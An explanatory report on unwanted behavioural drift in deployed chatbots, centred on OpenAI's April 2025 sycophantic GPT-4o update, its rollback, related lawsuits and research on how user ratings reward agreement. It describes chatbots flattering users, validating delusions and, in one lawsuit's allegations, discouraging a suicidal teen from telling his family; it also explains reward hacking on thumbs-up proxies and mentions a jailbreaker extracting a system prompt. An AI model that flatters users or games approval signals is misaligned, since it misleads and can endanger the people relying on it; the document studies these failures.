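# How deployed chatbots drift toward unwanted behaviour after updates

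## How a chatbot is updated and what counts as drift

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are online services that answer questions in ordinary language. Each one uses a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that run chatbots keep changing them while people use them, mostly to make them more accurate, faster or more pleasant. Some of these changes have unintentionally made a chatbot flatter its users, pick up odd verbal habits, insult people or do worse work. Behavioural drift is unwanted change of this kind.

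Developers update chatbots often. Between 22 January and 28 May 2026, OpenAI altered or replaced ChatGPT's Instant model, the one for quick replies, six times. Five of the changes appear in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and the sixth in MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, chats that had begun on them continued on newer models.

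### The parts behind the chat window

What a chatbot can do depends mostly on its model's *weights*, the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how likely each next word is. Weights stay fixed while people chat. To change them, a company trains the model further and replaces the old *checkpoint* (a saved copy of a model at one stage of its training) with a new one. Users see only a product name, which can refer to more than one set of weights. When GPT-6 reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, while free users and subscribers to the paid Go plan got GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

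A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Anthropic revises Claude's from time to time. For current models, it publishes only the version for some chats with web search turned off, in its archive *System prompts*. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the published prompts for two successive models. He found new instructions to keep answers short and to attempt a task before asking about minor details. Anthropic had also dropped an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison thought this was presumably because the new model no longer overused them.

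Many chatbots also have a *memory*, which feeds a user's past chats and files into new answers. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question on the same day and get different replies.

Developers can also change the software that serves the model. This software controls which model receives a message (through a *router*), how long the model may reason before answering, which tools it can use and which filters check the result. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the reasoning time on two ChatGPT settings because users preferred faster replies. It also shortened the time on a third setting by mistake, which it corrected in early February.

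These surrounding parts can matter a great deal. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran simulated conversations with troubled or conspiracy-minded users through both ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's API, the interface other software uses to call a model. GPT-4o, then an older ChatGPT model, showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other bad behaviour through the API as on the website. OpenAI's documentation presents the two as the same model, though outsiders cannot confirm that.

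A company can change any of these parts without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users experience. It examined seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed which dated version of its model its chatbot was using.

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) detected three changes that were not clearly indicated. Twice a day for 30 days, Vasilyev used the consumer apps to ask five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of the same 40 US presidential actions and 15 possible reforms.

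- On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training knowledge, and on exactly those days its comments ran about 16% longer.
- Mistral's chatbot began writing comments three to four times as long, with much lower stated confidence, after a switch that showed up in the interface mainly as a renamed option.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released a successor to Claude Opus 5, that model's scores moved sharply toward neutral. Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed, and Vasilyev could not find the cause.

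The Opus result calls for some caution because Vasilyev saw the data before choosing the five days. But comparing all the days before the successor's release with all the days after it still gave a significant difference on 11 of 12 measures.

### One question through an update

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter for a job and asks whether it is ready to send. The letter is decent, but it misspells the employer's name. The steps below follow *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

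**Pre-training.** The developer trains a model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but doesn't respond in a consistent way. Given the cover-letter question, it might answer, or it might continue the text with a second letter or a forum thread about job hunting. The later steps, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. Each of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o involved a new round of post-training.

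In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, the developer trains the model to imitate example responses written by people or other models. If a user asks for feedback on a draft, for instance, the example response might point out a misspelling and suggest a shorter second paragraph. After this training, the model replies as an adviser would.

In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model writes its own responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A score used this way is called a *reward signal*. OpenAI uses several, which cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The score often comes from a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict which responses people will prefer. *Preference training* is any training that moves a model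 toward responses people preferred, whether through a reward model or directly from pairs of responses.

The developer has to decide how much each signal counts. In the simplest scheme the total reward is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n,$$

where each *r* is one signal's score and each *w* is its share of the total. Take two replies to the cover-letter question and two signals, with invented numbers. "It's great, send it!" scores 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for user approval. "Nearly, but you've misspelt the company's name" scores 0.9 and 0.6. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.81 to 0.41. If accuracy counts for only 20%, the flattering reply wins by 0.76 to 0.66. The replies are the same in both cases, and so are the people judging them. How far the model then moves toward the winner depends on the *optimisation pressure*: how hard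 training pushes it toward high reward and away from its starting behaviour.

A user's thumbs-up is a *proxy signal*, something easy to count that stands in for what the developer actually wants, which here is a letter that gets an interview. Before anyone trains on thumbs-ups, a reply that collects many of them has probably helped. Once training rewards thumbs-ups, it rewards every way of earning them equally, including praise for a flawed letter. The count can then rise without the letters improving. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern about British universities, which FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, cites. In reinforcement learning, raising the score without doing what its designers wanted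 it to measure is usually called *reward hacking*.

**Offline evaluation.** OpenAI tries many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one candidate model. It tests the candidate without live users, on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. If no prompt in the sets resembles the cover-letter question, these tests will miss a change in how the model answers it. Staff also chat with the candidate to see how it behaves, and separate safety tests can block a launch.

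In an **A/B test**, the company gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. A user who is told their cover letter is great may well tap thumbs-up, and if an employer rejects them weeks later, none of these measures records it.

**Release.** The new version replaces the old one for everybody. If something goes wrong, the company can do a *rollback*, which replaces the new version with an earlier one. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant only to improve the length of replies, but automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. Even the developer may struggle to describe how a new version differs from the old one. In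 August 2024, OpenAI told users that people tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o, but admitted that it could not say exactly how the replies differed.

### What counts as drift

A deployed chatbot shows *behavioural drift* when its behaviour changes from one version or configuration to the next in a way its developer did not intend or later disowned. Usage varies, and Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, counts as drift any change in a model's stable tendencies, such as its readiness to refuse dangerous requests, whether or not the developer intended it.

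The "change" half of the definition is the easier one to put in numbers. *RADE* (2026), a paper on deploying language models safely, offers a simple statistic:

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{changed}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

*D* is the share of requests in a test set for which two successive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a human. A high value can mean that the update fixed something, and important changes can occur even when the value is low. For example, if the old version catches the misspelt name and the new one says the letter is great, both have answered, so *D* does not change. Someone therefore has to read the replies and know what the developer was trying to do.

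A chatbot can get worse during one long conversation, but this is a weakness rather than drift because the version stays the same throughout. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reported that models from early 2025 averaged about 90% on a set of tasks when given the full instructions at once, but 65% when given the same instructions piece by piece over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a follow-up on systems that look up documents, still found a decline in general, but at least one model kept nearly all of its performance. An update that unintentionally made this weakness worse would be drift.

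Changes that the company wanted but users hate are harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that users have "openly rebelled" when ChatGPT's personality changed. Such a change counts as drift only if the company later disowns it. This is a weakness in the definition, because a company could keep a change from counting by never admitting a mistake. But counting whatever users dislike would include every unpopular decision, even a deliberate cut in flattery. An *overcorrection*, a fix for one unwanted behaviour that produces the opposite one, counts as drift because the company did not want the overshoot.

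Sometimes a chatbot seems worse even though nothing has changed. As Kaplan points out, two runs of an unchanged model may give different results. When Vasilyev gave chatbots the same prompt twice in a row, each chatbot's two scores for the same presidential action differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points, depending on the chatbot, on a scale from −5 to +5. One disappointing answer is therefore very weak evidence of an update. Users have more than once accused a company of degrading a model that the company said it had not changed.

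Bad output that a user deliberately provokes is not evidence of drift if the previous version would have responded just as badly to the same provocation. The fair test is to try the same prompts on both versions. If the new version produces bad output much sooner, the update has changed something.

Microsoft's early chatbot Tay changed after release in a way its developer disowned, but this was not drift in the sense used here, because the change came through live contact with users rather than from a new version. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and it imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called it an experiment in real-time machine learning, and Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* reports that it used people's replies to refine its own conversational model. Within a day, hostile users had it producing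 racist and sexist abuse. Microsoft took it offline and apologised for the "unintended" tweets, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. In the update process described above, users' reactions affect the weights only when the company collects them and trains on them, which at least leaves room for tests in between. A chatbot's memory is more like Tay's learning, since it builds up from chats without a new release, but it affects only one user at a time.

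The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 went wrong without any update. Within its first week of limited public testing, it could become repetitive or give replies outside what the company called its "designed tone" in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gives two explanations: very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model tended to reflect the tone of the person typing. This was a failure of deployment rather than drift, because there was no earlier, better-behaved public version. Microsoft responded without retraining the model, by limiting conversations to six turns and letting users choose between more precise and more creative replies. In the first week, 71% of the ratings on Bing's AI-written search answers were thumbs-up.

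## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot began to praise almost anything users sent it. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reconstructed the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The company and the reporters agree on most of the events but differ on how clearly staff had seen the problem coming and how good the replacement was.

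### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It expected the change to be subtle and made no formal announcement, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Users complained right away, many with screenshots. VentureBeat (2025) described one user's proposal for a joke business selling "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius, praised it as "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised the user's clarity and self-trust. When a third mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

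Those three users were provoking the chatbot, and a screenshot can't show how the previous version would have answered. A Fortune reporter's experience is closer to ordinary use. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. The replies became steadily more effusive, with praise such as "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed this at first, then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea.

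The best evidence that the update changed ChatGPT's behaviour is OpenAI's own account. In its second post-mortem, the company wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was much faster than replacing the model. Goldman reported that the old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". This wording comes from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its hidden instructions.

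If Pliny's text is genuine, the old instruction may have made the flattery worse. But OpenAI did not list it among the causes, and it treated the new prompt as a stopgap. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt to control something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that instructing a model not to be sycophantic may only teach it to avoid sycophancy that people would notice.

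OpenAI started the rollback on 28 April. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published its first post-mortem late on 29 April and its second on 2 May.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. The company wrote that it had been trying to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not properly considered how people's interactions with a chatbot change over time. Willison called this post "relatively thin" and much preferred the second.

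In the second post, OpenAI said that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

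In the cover-letter example, the flattering reply won once accuracy counted for a small enough share of the total reward. Adding a new signal likewise reduces the shares of the existing ones. The new signal in this case, user ratings, was also biased, since users sometimes give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

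OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's stored memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have" played a part. It did not publish the weights or explain what the primary signal measured. It also did not report retraining the model with one of the changes left out. Such an experiment could show whether the ratings alone were enough to produce the flattery or whether the whole combination was needed.

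Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This is close to the explanation in OpenAI's first post, and it is compatible with the second post if user ratings caused most of the flattery, which outsiders cannot check.

It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first post, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, but in the second it presented the reward signal based on them as an addition. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. It may have used them in training in another way.

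### Why OpenAI released it

The update began as many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. Engineers picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them with some users. A version that staff came to call HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

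In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because researchers had until then judged their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure, saying that people return to a product they find useful.

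That is often true, but as a proxy, the return rate has the same weakness as a thumbs-up, because people may also come back for the praise.

User ratings therefore helped to train HH, and users' preferences and return visits then helped to select it from among the candidates. This made the A/B test a poor safeguard against flattery, because if ratings had taught the model to flatter, other users would probably like the flattery too.

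OpenAI's other checks also had gaps. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those the company used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, even though its written rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but the company had not yet made that work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

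The one check that did pick something up was the staff's informal chats with the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Accounts of what the staff found differ:

- According to OpenAI, some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.
- According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy.

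If OpenAI's version is right, managers overruled a hunch, whereas the employees' version means they overruled people who had correctly identified the problem. Both could be partly true, because staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a test result. The employees' version is more specific, and three of them support it, but they spoke months later, when everybody knew how HH had turned out.

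The model had good test results, but OpenAI's testers had misgivings about it. OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### Which version OpenAI restored

OpenAI told users they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", which it called the previous version of GPT-4o in its second post. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, a late March update, and report that it was also sycophantic.

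The two accounts could easily refer to the same version, since HH may well have replaced an update from late March. They differ on whether that version was "balanced". GG was presumably more balanced than HH, but Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", which suggests that HH was not the only update with this problem. OpenAI could have gone back to a version before GG, but it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

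HH was therefore the worst part of a longer problem. It was public for less than a week, but a milder sycophancy was present from at least late March. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model that some users found cold. GG and HH both count as drift because Altman disowned them.

There were warning signs before HH. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had not seen this behaviour before. Since GG came out in late March, some of those conversations may have been with an earlier version.

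Obvious flattery may have been easier to deal with than subtle flattery. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told VentureBeat that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later systems to flatter more skilfully. What happened with GG, the earlier version, fits this argument fairly well. OpenAI removed the April update, HH, within days after users mocked it, but put the subtler GG back into service.

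### Harm to users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

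These conversations show ChatGPT supporting delusions when it should have challenged them. It is harder to tell how much harm this added. The reporters were looking for such cases among hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have had a crisis anyway. They also did not sort the cases by model version. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of a crisis that developed over weeks or months, as some did.

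Other research from the period helps only a little. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures date from after GPT-4o stopped being the default, and there is no matching count from the spring, so they can't show how much GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed.

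In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of technology, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o did, but still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. So OpenAI was able to build a safer model within months, though this does not establish that GPT-4o caused any particular crisis.

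### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but also discouraged him from telling his family what he was planning and gave him practical instructions shortly before his death. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes the ChatGPT that Adam first used as "always validating".

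HH can't explain the whole case, because Adam began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, about a month before HH came out. If his parents are right about what ChatGPT was like in September 2024, it was also validating users well before GG.

After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This degradation is a different fault from sycophancy and is not in itself drift.

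More families sued in the following months. On 3 February 2026, a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate 12 cases so that one court could handle the questions they share. OpenAI supported this and Adam's father opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The order was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for anyone's injury or death. According to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the families, the cases share the claim that GPT-4o is a defective product.

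The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that made people psychologically dependent on it. In the petition that the Superior Court of California granted, their lawyers blame "heightened sycophancy", stored personal details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to prolong conversations. OpenAI has admitted that HH was too sycophantic but says this was unintentional. The plaintiffs have yet to prove that OpenAI deliberately used sycophancy to hold people's attention, or that sycophancy caused the deaths and injuries.

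The litigation has grown a good deal since then:

- In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths. The judge ruled that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).
- On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain, the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that it was manipulating users to increase engagement.
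- By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group had reached 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

A central question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, also from 1 December, reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

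The cases no longer all concern the spring of 2025. One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, long after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default. The father's allegations concern how ChatGPT behaved a year after the rollback, so even if he proves them, they will provide little evidence about HH or GG.

### What OpenAI promised to change

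The two post-mortems contain more than a dozen commitments, some of them very general. The table sets the more specific ones against later evidence.

| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Train models to be less sycophantic | GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Let users choose from several default personalities | Available by November 2025, with options such as "candid" and "quirky" |
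| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Work had begun before the rollback, and OpenAI decided to speed it up |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Problems still got through: the faulty o4-mini update of June 2025 reached users before monitoring caught it |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Partly kept: OpenAI's model release notes cover five of the six changes to ChatGPT's Instant model between January and May 2026 |
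| Block a launch over behaviour problems, even when the numbers look good | Hard to verify, because OpenAI need not disclose a launch it has blocked |
| Give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | Hard to verify, because OpenAI does not publish its reward weights |

OpenAI also said it might add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some updates before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing seven months later, do not mention one, but they list several safety measures beyond those OpenAI had promised. ChatGPT now encourages people to take breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI searches conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm. Parents can receive an alert if their child indicates a plan to self-harm.

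The promise to block launches matters most for preventing a repeat, because in April 2025 the testers noticed that something was wrong and the company released HH anyway. Keeping that promise would mean rejecting a version that users prefer, and OpenAI has remained under pressure to attract users. In October 2025, Turley told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

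## What user approval measures and what happens when models train on it

OpenAI released its April 2025 update because users liked it. People usually like a reply for good reasons, such as that it is correct or solves their problem. But they also tend to like a reply somewhat more when it agrees with them, so a company that trains on approval rewards agreement as well as those good qualities.

### What raters choose

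Companies often train reward models on pairs of replies to the same prompt, together with a record of which reply a person preferred. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 such pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic had published. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature counted:

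$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here *φᵢ* is +1 if reply A has more of feature *i*, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if both have the same amount. The number *αᵢ* is the feature's influence, and the function *σ* turns the total into a probability.

The formula correctly predicted raters' choices in 71.3% of the held-back pairs. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreeing with the user might raise it from 50% to 56% at most, all else equal. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

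Sharma and colleagues also tested how replies are rated when the user is wrong. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive defence of the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the defence above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the defence, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the defence higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

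Those raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they had no reason to feel flattered. They also couldn't look anything up, and some of them probably didn't notice when a persuasive argument supported a false claim. Ratings can therefore reward sycophancy even when it doesn't flatter the rater.

Agreement is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. For each of three datasets, including HH-RLHF, they calculated a gap, which is how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

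| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall (percentage points) | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters, imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public, using an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are modest, and many of the positive ones came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement, is too simple.

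In the last column, Chatbot Arena voters showed by far the strongest preference for agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This is less reassuring for companies that train on their users' ratings, because Arena voters are real users of the chatbots they judge, which makes their votes the most like a thumbs-up button. Someone with no stake in a quarrel may find it easier to prefer a reply that blames the user. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the replies, so having a stake may not explain the whole difference.

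### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Existing ratings can't fully separate flattery from everything else that makes a reply good. Experimenters can, by varying the flattery themselves.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

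Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also rated the sycophantic chatbot 8 to 9% higher for trust and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The same chats left them 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends.

Participants apparently had trouble recognising the flattery. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the two groups described the chatbot as objective about equally often.

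The earlier version also includes the instructions given to the chatbots in the live chats. One chatbot treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared approval with condemnation, so it isn't very surprising that people preferred approval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

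Other researchers have since added a middle option:

- In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one won 54.6% of the choices, against the third it would get by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best. They were not significantly more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.
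- *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective one and two sycophantic ones on everyday tasks. On a five-point scale, participants gave the objective chatbot 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. But the ordinary chatbot did about as well as the sycophantic ones.

The second result suggests that people dislike getting less validation than usual but don't necessarily want more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides stronger evidence for this. In the study, 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some first consulted an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the way the person was leaning. Others consulted a version instructed to be more sycophantic, for which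 the difference was 59 points.

Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current chatbots may already give close to the amount of validation people like best. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

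These results can be reconciled because the experiments used different tasks and starting points. Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels, where people want support and nobody can check the answer, while many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks concerned money or had a correct answer. The starting point matters because moving from condemnation to approval raises ratings a lot, whereas moving from ordinary validation to heavy flattery may lower them.

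Users preferred OpenAI's April update to its already flattering predecessor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have had enough flattery. One possible explanation is that researchers who tell a chatbot to flatter have to guess what people will enjoy, while training on ratings favours whichever kinds of flattery users reward.

Ratings can also miss sycophancy that makes a chatbot less useful. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices problem-solving tasks and either a highly sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one. Users of the less sycophantic chatbot felt they had improved more, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful or reliable they found their chatbot. When the less sycophantic chatbot corrected one participant's mistaken theory about a machine-learning problem, the participant ignored the correction and then gave the chatbot a lower rating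 for reliability.

### Thumbs in real conversations

Experiments last a few minutes and usually have low stakes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied ordinary conversations with Claude. It looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

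The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

The ratings were different when the conversation contained signs that harm had actually occurred:

- Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Some thanked Claude with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes".
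- Users who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values gave far fewer. Many of them had sent a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say they regretted it.

Users can mark down bad advice once they know it was bad. A user who still believes a conspiracy theory from a chatbot's reply doesn't yet know the reply was bad, so their thumbs-up rewards it.

The data are limited because people choose whether to rate, their rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Users may have given some of these conversations a thumbs-up for other reasons, such as warmth during a crisis.

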